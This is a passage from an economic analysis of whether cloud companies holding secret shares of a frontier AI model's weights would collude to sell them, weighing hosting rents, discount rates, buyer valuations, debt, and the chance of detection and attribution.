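Yet the same hosts would have accepted the $300 million offer at any discount rate above 29%, because that offer did not change with the rate. At 12% a year, a buyer who gains about $8.4 million a quarter from permanent use of the weights would pay $300 million. If everyone discounted at 30% instead, that buyer would pay only $132 million, and the hosts would refuse because they would expect to lose $295 million. At 5%, the buyer would pay $691 million, but the hosts would expect to lose $1.63 billion.

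This qualifies a standard claim in game theory, that patience favours honesty. The claim has experimental support. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. A random rule decided whether each game continued, and the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced cheating. But cheating in such a game brings a gain only in that round, so a longer future increases what a cheater stands to lose without increasing the gain, whereas with leaked weights it increases both.

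Other authors have found exceptions for different reasons. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, model a conflict that becomes more wasteful as the parties value the future more. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long future makes agreements between states easier to enforce but harder to reach, because each side holds out for better terms. Hosts bargaining over a leak might also hold out, and the delay would help the developer, though it would be unwise to rely on this.

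A fixed fine behaves as Lin and colleagues would predict. If each traced host also pays F, the condition becomes

qk(δm + (1 − δ)F) ≥ v

so only the fraction 1 − δ of the fine counts towards each period. In the running example, a fine of $100 million per host raises the highest use value that the hosts would refuse by $2.8 million a quarter. At 5% a year it would add just $1.2 million. Against a buyer who can use the weights indefinitely, then, a large fine may do less than a modest increase in rent.

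### When patience does matter

The cancellation requires that the buyer and the hosts use the same discount rate and that the two streams last equally long. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

Suppose the hosts discount at 12% a year and the buyer, perhaps a government that borrows cheaply, at 5%. The hosts still expect to lose $696 million, but the buyer would now pay more than 82 times its quarterly use value, compared with about 36 times at 12%. The hosts can therefore resist the buyer's offer only if the use value is below $8.4 million a quarter, less than half the earlier limit. A lower discount rate for the buyer thus harms the developer, although a lower rate for the hosts helps it.

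The chance that the contract ends for unrelated reasons has a similar effect. If that chance is 3.6% a quarter and the buyer could keep using the weights after the contract ends, the limit falls from $19.4 million to about $8.3 million. But if the event that ends the contract, such as the release of a much better model, also makes the weights worthless, it shortens both the host's income and the buyer's gains, and the two effects still cancel.

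Now let the rents continue for H more periods and the weights stay useful for U periods. With equal discount factors, a leak today doesn't pay if

qkmδ(1 − δ^H) ≥ v(1 − δ^U)

The table gives the highest use value per quarter that the two hosts would refuse today. It leaves out the temptation to wait until the contract has almost ended to leak the weights.

| How long the streams last | 5% a year | 12% a year | 30% a year |
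|---|---|---|---|
| Rents and use value equally long | $19.8 million | $19.4 million | $18.7 million |
| Rents 12 quarters, use value 4 | $56.5 million | $52.3 million | $44.2 million |
| Rents 4 quarters, use value 12 | $6.9 million | $7.2 million | $7.9 million |

Greater patience makes a leak less attractive to a host, as is usually claimed, when the hosting income lasts longer than the weights stay useful, but slightly more attractive when the weights stay useful for longer than the income lasts. In both cases, these two durations matter far more than the discount rate. A developer would gain more from contracts that outlast each model's usefulness than from choosing unusually patient hosts.

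### What the weights could earn

No public price seems to exist for stolen frontier weights, so the evidence on v and P is indirect. A buyer won't pay more than the weights are worth to it, or more than it would cost to get an equivalent model another way. The hosts won't accept less than their expected loss, which is $696 million for two hosts in the running example. If the buyer's limit is higher, some price suits both sides. Bargaining power affects only how they split the gain, so a developer should plan for the buyer's full limit.

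The best figures on what a frontier model earns are for OpenAI. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates the revenue and costs of everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing needed to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion over four months, or $1.5 billion a quarter. After salaries, marketing and administration, OpenAI roughly broke even.

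A buyer of stolen weights wouldn't inherit OpenAI's customers or brand and could hardly advertise the product, so the $1.5 billion is best read as a ceiling on what one buyer could gain from using the weights commercially in late 2025. A buyer that had to build a business from nothing might earn nothing. But the hosts in the running example can resist only $19.4 million a quarter, less than 1.5% of this ceiling, and a buyer with an established business would need only a small share of the market to outbid their rents.

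The buyer might not need to sell anything either. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users in 2025, or about a third of its $13.1 billion revenue. At that ratio, a company that pays $30 million a quarter to use a model would save almost $20 million by running a stolen copy, if it could do so as cheaply as OpenAI. Few companies could, but private use would be much harder to notice than a rival product.

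### What an equivalent model would cost

A buyer could also train its own model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI programmes, puts the cost of training programmes for 2026 frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes that a single frontier run in 2026 costs about $1.5 billion.

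A buyer that could repeat xAI's work for $490 million would rather train its own model than pay the hosts' minimum of $696 million. But the $490 million covers only the final training run, which is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went on the final runs of models it released, and the rest went largely on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A buyer without OpenAI's experience would have to repeat some of this work, so stolen weights could save it several times the cost of the final run.

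Companies following the leading AI developers can skip part of the search for methods that work. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai reported research computing costs of $141 million and $216 million, respectively, each over about a year. Their models aren't necessarily substitutes for the best American ones, but these sums suggest what a capable company has to spend to follow some way behind the frontier.

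Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is cheaper still. A buyer can often collect those outputs as an ordinary customer. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models this way. In the scenario analysis, the cost of reaching the previous frontier by distillation and further training of open models falls from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions. A buyer content with last year's capabilities therefore has little reason to pay hundreds of millions for stolen weights, so the leak price depends mainly on buyers who need the current frontier.

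The clearest comparison for what leaked weights are worth to one company is the price of a licence. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026) relays one analyst's estimate that the deal could be worth $5 billion in total. According to The Information's *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model* (2026), Apple has complete access to the model in its own data centres and can use it to produce smaller ones. 9to5Mac adds that this access lets a smaller model learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers. A thief with the weights could also train a smaller model this way, unlike an ordinary customer.

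A billion dollars a year is $250 million a quarter, about 13 times the use value that the hosts in the running example can resist. That price overstates what a thief would pay, because Apple can use the model openly on its own devices. The deal is also a cloud computing contract, so part of the price may be for services other than the weights. Still, the deal shows that access to a frontier model can be worth far more to one large company than the example's hosts stand to lose.

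### The computers to run it

A buyer needs chips to earn anything from a model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters takes up 1.2 terabytes and fits in the memory of one or two large AI servers, so almost any serious buyer could run a copy for its own staff. Serving the public would cost far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

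Scarce computing therefore limits v more than it limits who can use the weights. It also means a developer should worry more about a cloud company with spare chips, which would get more from the weights than a buyer that had to build a data centre first. The hosts are cloud companies, so they might use the rebuilt model internally instead of selling it, in which case v is its value to them.

### Resale and lost exclusivity

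Whoever buys the weights can sell copies, and so can the hosts, which still have their shares. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020), in *Reselling Information*, study this problem with one seller and several buyers who bargain in pairs. Once one buyer has the information, its price falls towards zero as chances to trade become more frequent, because the seller and the first buyer compete for every later sale. Each buyer would therefore rather buy second. If all of them can wait, nobody pays much to be first and the seller earns almost nothing.

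The seller can do better by choosing one buyer and refusing to deal with anyone else until that buyer has paid. In an example with two buyers, the seller then gets half of what the information is worth to the chosen buyer. However many buyers there are, the seller can't earn more this way than the information is worth to one of them. For weights, this suggests that P depends on the buyer who values them most, not on the whole market.

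Ali and colleagues also describe a way round this limit. The seller first sells worthless tokens to all buyers but one, and then sells the information to the buyer without a token. Buyers pay for tokens because whoever lacks one has to pay the high first price for the information. The seller earns as much as if resale were impossible. Hosts could try something similar by collecting money from several buyers before releasing the weights. But the buyers would need to know who had already paid, which would be difficult in a secret market for stolen goods.

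Lin and colleagues' model assumes that one buyer's use of the weights doesn't reduce their value to another. But commercial buyers often want an advantage over competitors, so a second copy makes the weights less valuable to them. Lin and colleagues sketch how to include this by multiplying each future round's value by the chance that the buyer still has exclusive access. Suppose exclusive use is worth $8.4 million a quarter, and each quarter there is a 10% chance that a second copy appears and makes the weights worthless to the buyer. The buyer's limit then drops from $300 million to about $67 million.

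The hosts would like to promise the buyer that they won't sell the weights again, but no court will enforce that promise. With a threshold of 2 of 3, the host left out of the first sale could also join one of the others in a second sale. The risk of another sale makes a secret sale less profitable than the use value alone suggests, at least when the buyer cares about exclusivity. A company that only wants to cut its own AI bill doesn't care about exclusivity, and would pay nearly as much for the weights even if another buyer already had them.

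### Buyers that don't want a profit

A government might want frontier weights for intelligence work, cyber operations or independence from foreign suppliers. The weights could be worth more to it than any of the commercial figures, and there seems to be no public estimate of what a government would pay.

The cost of building a national alternative gives a rough idea of what stolen weights are worth to a government. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion. A government that wants to serve a whole country still needs a lot of hardware, so stolen weights save it the cost of training and research but not all of the infrastructure. For a smaller intelligence use, the weights may replace nearly the entire investment. A government barred from buying enough chips to train a model has no domestic alternative at any price, so the cost of training doesn't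 limit what it would offer for the weights.

Rents large enough to stop hosts from selling the weights to a commercial buyer may therefore be too small to stop them from selling to a state. A developer that regards states as likely buyers would need either to make hosts lose much more from a leak or to use protection that doesn't depend on price.

### Secret sale or public release

Hosts could also publish the weights. This would probably harm the developer more than a single secret sale, since anyone with enough chips could run the model. But it would normally earn the hosts less, because nobody needs to buy weights they can download.

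In a secret sale, the buyer also has a reason to help conceal the leak, to protect its exclusive use of the weights and to avoid prosecution. This lowers q, the chance that the developer traces the leak. After a public release, the developer knows the weights have leaked but still has to work out which hosts were responsible.

Leakers can also lose their rents by publishing the weights, even if nobody identifies them. Once the weights are public, the developer has no reason to keep paying extra for secret-shared hosting of that model. If it ends all three contracts in the running example, each leaker is certain to lose its whole continuation value of $696 million, compared with an average loss of half that from a secret sale. Two hosts would then need more than $1.39 billion between them to publish, twice their minimum for a secret sale.

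Only a sponsor that gains from the developer's loss would pay so much for a free release. A rival might, if it expected to win enough of the developer's customers, and so might a hostile government. The sponsor could pay less if the developer kept its hosts on for the next model, because untraced leakers would then keep their rents. The minimum would fall back to $696 million, unless knowing for certain that the weights had leaked led the developer to investigate more thoroughly.

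## How much hosting income is at risk, and at what rate should it be discounted?

The running example gives each host a rent of $20 million a quarter and discounts it at 12% a year. A developer can't find either number in a contract. Most of the contract price covers chips, buildings and electricity, and the host could earn much of the remainder from another customer. The discount rate depends on the host's finances and on how likely the contract is to survive.

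### From revenue to rent

A company that rents out AI chips can have large revenue and still lose money. CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion and a net loss of $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave's Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026) reports an operating profit of $207 million, less than six cents per dollar of revenue, and interest expense four times the operating profit.

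Profit is still not rent, because a host that loses a contract can rent the same chips to somebody else. Suppose a host reserves 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a developer at $3.00 per chip-hour. The going rate in mid-October 2026 was $2.74, according to an index of actual transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The other figures here are invented:

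| Per quarter | This contract | Another customer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 87.6 million chip-hours | $262.8 million | $240.0 million |
| Cost of chips, buildings, electricity and staff | $210.0 million | $210.0 million |
| Extra staff and audits for this contract | $2.8 million | none |
| Profit | $50.0 million | $30.0 million |

Each quarter, the contract generates $263 million in revenue, $50 million in profit and $20 million in rent. If these amounts continued forever and were discounted at 12% a year, the revenue would be worth $9.1 billion and the rent $696 million. The host's stake is the rent, so a developer that used revenue instead would overestimate the stake by a factor of about 13.

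The cost of the chips doesn't affect the comparison because the host pays it either way. CoreWeave's net loss therefore doesn't show that its contracts carry no rent, since a company can lose money overall and still be much worse off without a particular customer.

The table assumes that a new customer takes over the chips immediately. If the chips stood idle, the host would save electricity but would still have to pay for the chips and buildings. If it saved $40 million a quarter, an idle quarter would cost it $200 million, a one-time loss equal to ten quarters of rent. In a slump, the fear of empty data centres could deter a leak more than the premium in the contract does.

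### When chips are scarce

Chips were scarce in 2026. In April, an analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) said that AI companies were running out of computing capacity. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (2026) cites figures showing that H100 rental prices had risen 35% since January, and that even six-year-old A100s cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

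Estimates of the increase vary a lot. For Nvidia's newer B200 chip, the same figures show a rise of 120%, while UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports a rise from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80. Both show an increase, and an increase of any size weakens the deterrent in two ways.

First, a host can replace a lost contract quickly. If its chips stood idle for two weeks instead of a quarter, the one-off loss in the example would fall from $200 million to about $31 million.

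Second, the going rate rises to the contract price. The example's rent disappears once other customers pay $2.97 an hour, only 8% more than the October rate. The median advertised price that month was already $3.53. If the host could get that much, it would earn $49 million a quarter more without the contract than with it. UDN reports that customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the previous two years were paying less than the current market price. A host with such a contract has a negative rent, so it would gain from being dismissed unless dismissal brought other losses.

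A fall in chip prices has the opposite effect, because a fixed-price contract becomes more valuable to the host as long as the developer can pay. A developer that wants a steady deterrent could instead promise to pay the host a fixed margin above the market rate.

Some hosts could also use the chips themselves. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. Elon Musk described the deal as short-term because SpaceX might need the computing power back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (2026). For a host like this, the chips are worth at least the market price elsewhere.

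### What the current agreements disclose

No developer is known to have signed a contract for secret-shared hosting, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary agreements between developers and cloud companies. These cover two different businesses, renting machines to a developer and reselling the developer's finished model to the cloud company's own customers.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing contains the most detailed terms, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists them by supplier. Stanciuc's *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (2026) and Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* (2026) cover the smaller Volta and Akamai deals. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) and The Tech Portal's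 *Anthropic enters $200Bn agreement with Google for cloud and TPU chips* (2026) cover OpenAI's rental deals. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* (2026) describe the reselling terms. A dash marks a term that these sources don't give.

| Agreement | What the cloud sells | Value | Length | Who can end it early |
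|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Oracle | Machine time | $300 billion | 5 years | – |
| OpenAI–Amazon | Machine time | $38 billion, later raised by $100 billion | 7 years for the original deal | – |
| Anthropic–Google | Machine time | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google fails to fix a material breach |
| Anthropic–Amazon | Machine time | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic, if Amazon fails to fix a material breach |
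| Anthropic–Microsoft | Machine time | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Anthropic, for an unfixed breach or undelivered capacity |
| Anthropic–SpaceX | Machine time | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Anthropic–Nscale | Machine time | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Anthropic, for an unfixed breach or missed targets |
| Anthropic–Lambda | Machine time | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Anthropic, for an unfixed breach or missed delivery; either side, for most of it, if Lambda can't secure a site in time |
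| Anthropic–Volta | Machine time | $10 billion | 6 years | – |
| Anthropic–Akamai | Machine time | $1.8 billion | – | – |
| Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds | Access to the model | $2.16 billion of sales in 2025, of which the clouds kept about 16% | – | – |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Access to the model | Microsoft keeps all the revenue; it used to pass on 20% | – | – |

Both developers rent from several companies, so neither has an exclusive supplier, although Anthropic has called Amazon its primary provider. Neither the developers nor their suppliers have disclosed whether any supplier has a narrower exclusive right, such as a first claim on new business.

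Headline figures are unreliable guides to the size and length of these deals. In May 2026 the press reported that Anthropic would pay Google about $200 billion over five years, but the filing's firm minimum is $114.5 billion over seven. The SpaceX deal was first described as $1.25 billion a month for three years. According to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026), Musk then explained that it was a 180-day lease, after which either side could leave with 90 days' notice. After the first 180 days, a host with those terms can be sure of only 90 more days' rent.

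Anthropic's other contracts are much firmer, but this also protects a host that leaks the weights. About 80% of Anthropic's commitments, then $518 billion, was non-cancellable or due whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026). A leak would presumably count as a material breach that nobody can fix. But the developer would have to prove the leak, and a strong suspicion might not be enough to stop payments under a non-cancellable contract.

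No source gives the premium over the market rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of this revenue is rent. The running example's $20 million a quarter is possible. Microsoft's minimum averages about $1.7 billion a quarter, so a premium of 1.2% would yield that amount. Volta's contract averages about $417 million a quarter, so the premium would have to be nearly 5%.

A cloud company may earn economic rent more easily by reselling a model than by renting out machines. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) explains that the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But if customers lose access to Claude, the cloud company loses the whole fee only from those who leave its cloud, because it still earns something from those who switch to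 another model there.

### What else a host would lose

A developer can threaten to end all its business with a host, including machine rental and reselling. W should then include the rents from every contract that a traced leak would end. This could multiply what a large cloud company stands to lose, but only if a breach of one contract allows the developer to end the others. It is unclear from the disclosed terms whether it does.

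The developer also has to be willing to carry out the threat of dismissal. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move away from SpaceX's data centres would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. With 2-of-3 sharing, a leak involves two hosts. If the developer dismisses both, the remaining host can't run the model alone, so the developer has to find replacements first. When hosts are scarce, it may keep one that it believes leaked the weights.

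Some hosts own part of the developer. Amazon holds roughly 9% of Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. In November 2026, Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners including Google and Microsoft, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. A shareholder bears part of the damage that a leak does to the developer, whether or not anyone traces it. If the host owns a fraction s of the developer and a leak lowers the developer's value by D, the condition for honesty becomes

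q(W + F) + sD ≥ L

The new term is not multiplied by q, so equity is useful where detection is weak. How much it helps depends on D, the developer's loss from the leak. If the developer lost only the $300 million that the buyer in the running example gains, a 9% shareholder would bear $27 million, far less than the $150 million it would get from the leak. For the shareholding alone to deter the leak, the developer would have to lose about $1.7 billion. That is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's $1.02 trillion valuation at the top of the offering's price range, so a serious leak could easily cost that much.

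But a host can sell its shares before it leaks. The large clouds also develop rival models, so they might gain in that business what they lose as shareholders. Owning shares therefore gives Amazon and Google a reason not to leak that a small host without shares lacks, but the deterrent is smaller than sD.

A host that leaks may also lose the chance to host the developer's future models. The running example already includes this loss, because its rent is open-ended only if the host moves on to each successor when a model retires. A developer estimating the value of a contract for one model should add income from later contracts only to the extent that the host expects to win them.

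Losing other customers' trust can matter more to a host than any of this. CoreWeave rents machines to OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026), a German market report, attributes about 67% of its 2025 revenue to Microsoft. Customers like these keep valuable secrets on a host's machines and would have reason to leave a host that had sold another customer's weights. They can react only if they learn about the leak and believe the accusation, so a developer that drops a host without publicizing the leak gives up this part of the deterrent. A shortage of hosting capacity also weakens the deterrent, because customers have fewer places to go.

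### The cost of capital

The discount rate starts with the host's borrowing rate, which differs widely between large and small clouds. In mid-October 2026, Oracle's bonds due in 2032 yielded 7.24% and CoreWeave's 14.8%, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%* (2026). By the start of December, CoreWeave's yield had reached about 16.7%, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* (2026).

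In the running example, a host earns rent of $20 million a quarter. Its continuation value is $1.13 billion if it discounts at Oracle's 7.24%, and $508 million at 16.7%. A developer that traces half of all leaks can therefore threaten the host with an expected loss of $567 million at the lower rate or $254 million at the higher one. Both exceed the $150 million gain from leaking, so even a very high cost of capital doesn't remove the deterrent on its own.

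Bond yields understate the rate at which the owners of a risky host should discount its future rents. Part of the yield compensates lenders for the chance of default, but lenders usually recover some of their money after a default, while the owners of a failed host may lose all their future rents.

Default insurance prices give a rough idea of the difference. In early November 2026, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about 11% of the insured sum per year, compared with about 3% for Oracle and 1.4% for Nvidia, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026). Under the common assumption that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar, 11% a year implies a yearly chance of default of about 18%. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers also charge for taking the risk. Combining 18% with Oracle's borrowing rate gives a discount rate of about 31% a year, close to the 29% at which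 the hosts in the running example start to leak.

### The chance that the contract ends

Termination reduces future rent in the same way as a host's default. If r is the cost of capital per period and h is the chance that the contract ends before the next payment, then

δ = (1 − h)/(1 + r)

Suppose a contract has a 25% chance of ending each year, or about 7% each quarter. At a cost of capital of 12% a year, this lowers the quarterly discount factor δ from 0.972 to about 0.905. That is below the running example's critical value of 0.9375, so the hosts leak. Their continuation value is $190 million, so they expect to lose $95 million by leaking and gain $150 million.

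The table gives the expected loss per host for different combinations. Each figure has to exceed $150 million to deter the leak.

| Cost of capital per year | No chance of termination | 10% a year | 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.24% | $567 million | $223 million | $107 million |
| 12% | $348 million | $178 million | $95 million |
| 16.7% | $254 million | $149 million | $86 million |

If the yearly chance of termination is 25%, future hosting income doesn't deter even the host with the lowest cost of capital from leaking the weights. Reducing that chance to 10% helps more than finding a host with a cost of capital of 7.24% instead of 16.7%, at least for the two hosts with lower costs of capital.

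A 25% chance is plausible. Anthropic's five largest deals would cost it an estimated $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its annual revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If its growth slowed, it would have to cut spending wherever its contracts allowed. It is also moving work away from ordinary clouds. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) describes a strategy of leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that other companies run for it. Secret-shared hosting is slow and expensive, so a developer might abandon it as soon as trusted hardware looked good enough.

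### How one study estimates the discount factor

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, build δ from the same two parts. They study companies that run language models for a blockchain service and put down a deposit. The service audits a sample of the answers and takes part of the deposit if it catches a company using a cheaper model than it promised. With one round per day, their discount factor is

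δ = (1 − r_out)(1 − r_cap)

where r_out is the daily chance that a company leaves the service and r_cap is the daily cost of keeping money locked up. They estimate r_out at 0.5% to 1.5% from 90 days of departures from EigenLayer, a system on the Ethereum blockchain that manages such deposits. For r_cap they use 0.013% to 0.020%, based on the yield that the money could earn elsewhere. The chance of leaving is thus at least 25 times as important as the cost of capital.

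The formula makes sense, but the δ of 0.92 to 0.98 that Shang and colleagues report doesn't follow from it. Their inputs give about 0.985 (0.985 × 0.9998) at the low end and about 0.995 (0.995 × 0.99987) at the high end. A δ of 0.92 would require about 8% of the companies to leave every day. Their range would be roughly right for five-day rounds, but they define a round as one day.

The mistake also affects how long they expect a company to stay. They calculate 12 to 50 days but note that companies stay for several months. The corrected range of 66 to 195 days fits that observation much better. The correction also strengthens their main finding, about penalties that shrink along with the deposit, because the problem with such penalties gets worse as δ rises.

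Neither range applies directly to hosts. A daily δ of 0.985 to 0.995 corresponds to about 0.25 to 0.63 per quarter, far below the 0.9375 required in the running example. Companies can leave EigenLayer within days, whereas a host may sign for several years. A developer could still use the method to estimate h from how often similar hosting contracts have ended early, instead of assuming that a ten-year contract will last ten years.

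### When a host has little left to lose

The condition for honesty assumes that the host bears its own losses. Limited liability breaks this assumption, because a company's owners can lose their investment but don't have to pay its remaining debts. If the company is close to bankruptcy, most of the loss from a leak falls on its lenders.

Suppose a host in the running example must repay $2.5 billion next quarter. Its whole business, including $696 million of future hosting rents, is worth $2.4 billion. If it stays honest, the lenders take everything and the owners get nothing. If it leaks the weights, it gains $150 million. Half the time the developer doesn't trace the leak, so the business is worth $2.55 billion and the owners keep $50 million after paying the debt. The other half of the time the host loses its contract and goes bankrupt, and the owners get nothing, just as they would have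 if it had stayed honest.

A leak is worth $25 million to the owners on average, so they prefer it. The company as a whole has an expected loss of $198 million, and the lenders lose more than that. A larger fine wouldn't change the owners' decision, because a bankrupt company can't pay it. The threat of prison might, because bankruptcy doesn't protect the people who carried out the sale.

Some existing hosts carry enough debt to make this a practical concern. CoreWeave expected to owe about $1.1 billion in interest for the last three months of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, and its unsecured bonds traded below 75 cents on the dollar by December. But it had $132.5 billion of future business under contract. Nothing suggests that CoreWeave would sell a customer's secrets, but a developer should check a host's debts as carefully as its security, both before and during the contract.

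A healthy host can also have little to lose if it receives its income early. Asianet Newsable reports that CoreWeave planned to rely more on advance payments from customers. Money that a developer has already paid no longer deters a leak unless the host would have to return it. Borrowing against a contract can have the same effect. CoreWeave has borrowed through a separate entity that pledges chips used under contracts with Meta, and the income from Meta repays the lenders. If a host financed secret-shared hosting this way and the lenders had no claim on the parent company, the parent could spend the money at once, and the lenders would bear much of the loss if the contract were cancelled.

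New companies are harder to judge. Volta had launched about a week before reports of its $10 billion deal with Anthropic. A company that young probably has little that a court could seize, so the threat of a fine would barely deter it. But the contract may be most of Volta's business. Its owners would then have a strong reason to keep it, provided that it pays more than the chips could earn elsewhere and that they haven't already borrowed against the extra income.

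## How do detection and attribution change the condition?

Attribution, which has probability q after a leak, requires the developer to learn that somebody else has the weights and then work out which hosts supplied the shares. In the basic condition, a host loses its contract only if both happen, so detection alone doesn't deter leaks.

Let a be the chance that the developer notices a leak and b the chance that it then identifies the hosts, so that q = ab. In the running example, each leaking host gains $150 million and risks future rents worth $696 million, so honesty requires a q of at least 0.22. A developer that notices half of all leaks has to identify the hosts in 43% of those cases. If it notices fewer than 22% of leaks, even perfect investigators couldn't make up the difference. (As before, formulas and dollar figures without a named author are new derivations.)

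### When identification takes time

An investigation can take years, and the host collects rent throughout. If dismissal comes d quarters later than the basic condition assumes, the host still loses everything after that point, but the loss is further away. The condition without a fine becomes

q × δ^d × W ≥ L

With q at 0.5, a year's delay lowers the expected loss from $348 million to $311 million, and three years lower it to $248 million. Both are still well above $150 million. Delay is much more harmful if the contract might end before the developer finishes investigating. The table shows the lowest q that keeps the hosts honest, at a 12% cost of capital:

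| Extra delay | Contract never ends early | 10% chance a year of ending | 25% chance a year of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 1 year | 0.24 | 0.52 | Impossible |
| 2 years | 0.27 | 0.65 | Impossible |
| 3 years | 0.30 | 0.81 | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the hosts would leak even if they were certain to be caught.

Evidence may also turn up gradually, for instance when an employee of the buyer changes jobs and talks. *When One Leak Pays Forever* includes a version of its model in which every round brings the same fresh chance of tracing the leakers. Applied to lost rents, with θ as the chance per quarter, it replaces q with

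θ/(1 − δ(1 − θ))

In the running example, θ needs to be about 0.8% a quarter, or 3% a year, because a host that expects to keep its contract forever could be caught at any point over a very long time. The required chance rises to 14% a year if the contract has a 10% chance of ending each year, and to 71% if that chance is 25%. The formula assumes that evidence never disappears. I expect it to disappear in practice, as logs expire and people forget, which would make the 3% figure too low.

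A host that sells its shares without being identified also receives shares of the next model and can sell those too. This doesn't change the condition, because if one leak doesn't pay, neither does a series of them. But when the condition fails, the developer may lose several models to the same hosts.

### Why the weights don't identify the leakers

Any two of the three hosts can rebuild exactly the same weights, so a developer that finds a copy has three possible pairs to consider, each of which leaves one host innocent. Each host belongs to two of the pairs, so without other evidence each has a two-thirds probability of being guilty, which is hardly enough to win a lawsuit.

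Recovering the shares themselves wouldn't prove which hosts leaked them either. In the earlier three-host example, hosts 1 and 2 know two points on the line 37 + 44x, so they can calculate host 3's share, 68, and give it to the buyer in place of one of their own. Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) warn in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that, under common schemes, a group large enough to decrypt can frame innocent members in this way.

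The developer may have no suspects because it may not even know that the weights have leaked. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, point out that whoever distributed the shares can't tell that the holders have pooled them unless it can watch their communications. If a buyer runs the model only for its own staff, the developer also has no public use of the model to find.

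Requiring every host's share would make attribution easier. Under 3-of-3 sharing, a rebuilt copy implicates all three hosts if the developer can rule out theft by hackers or its own employees. Ruling out employees may be difficult because the developer keeps a complete copy of the weights.

### Dismissing every host

If the developer dismisses all three hosts whenever it can't tell which two leaked, every leak it notices leads to punishment, so q rises to a. Suppose it notices 80% of leaks and can identify the two leakers in five eighths of those, which gives the running example's q of 0.5. Dismissing everyone raises q to 0.8 and a leaker's expected loss from $348 million to $557 million.

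How much this weakens an honest host's reason to refuse depends on what it expects the others to do. Let z be the chance that the other two hosts will make the sale without it. If it refuses, it still loses its contract whenever they leak and the developer notices, so it keeps (1 − az)W on average. If it joins the leak, it has L + (1 − a)W. Refusing is at least as good when

a(1 − z)W ≥ L

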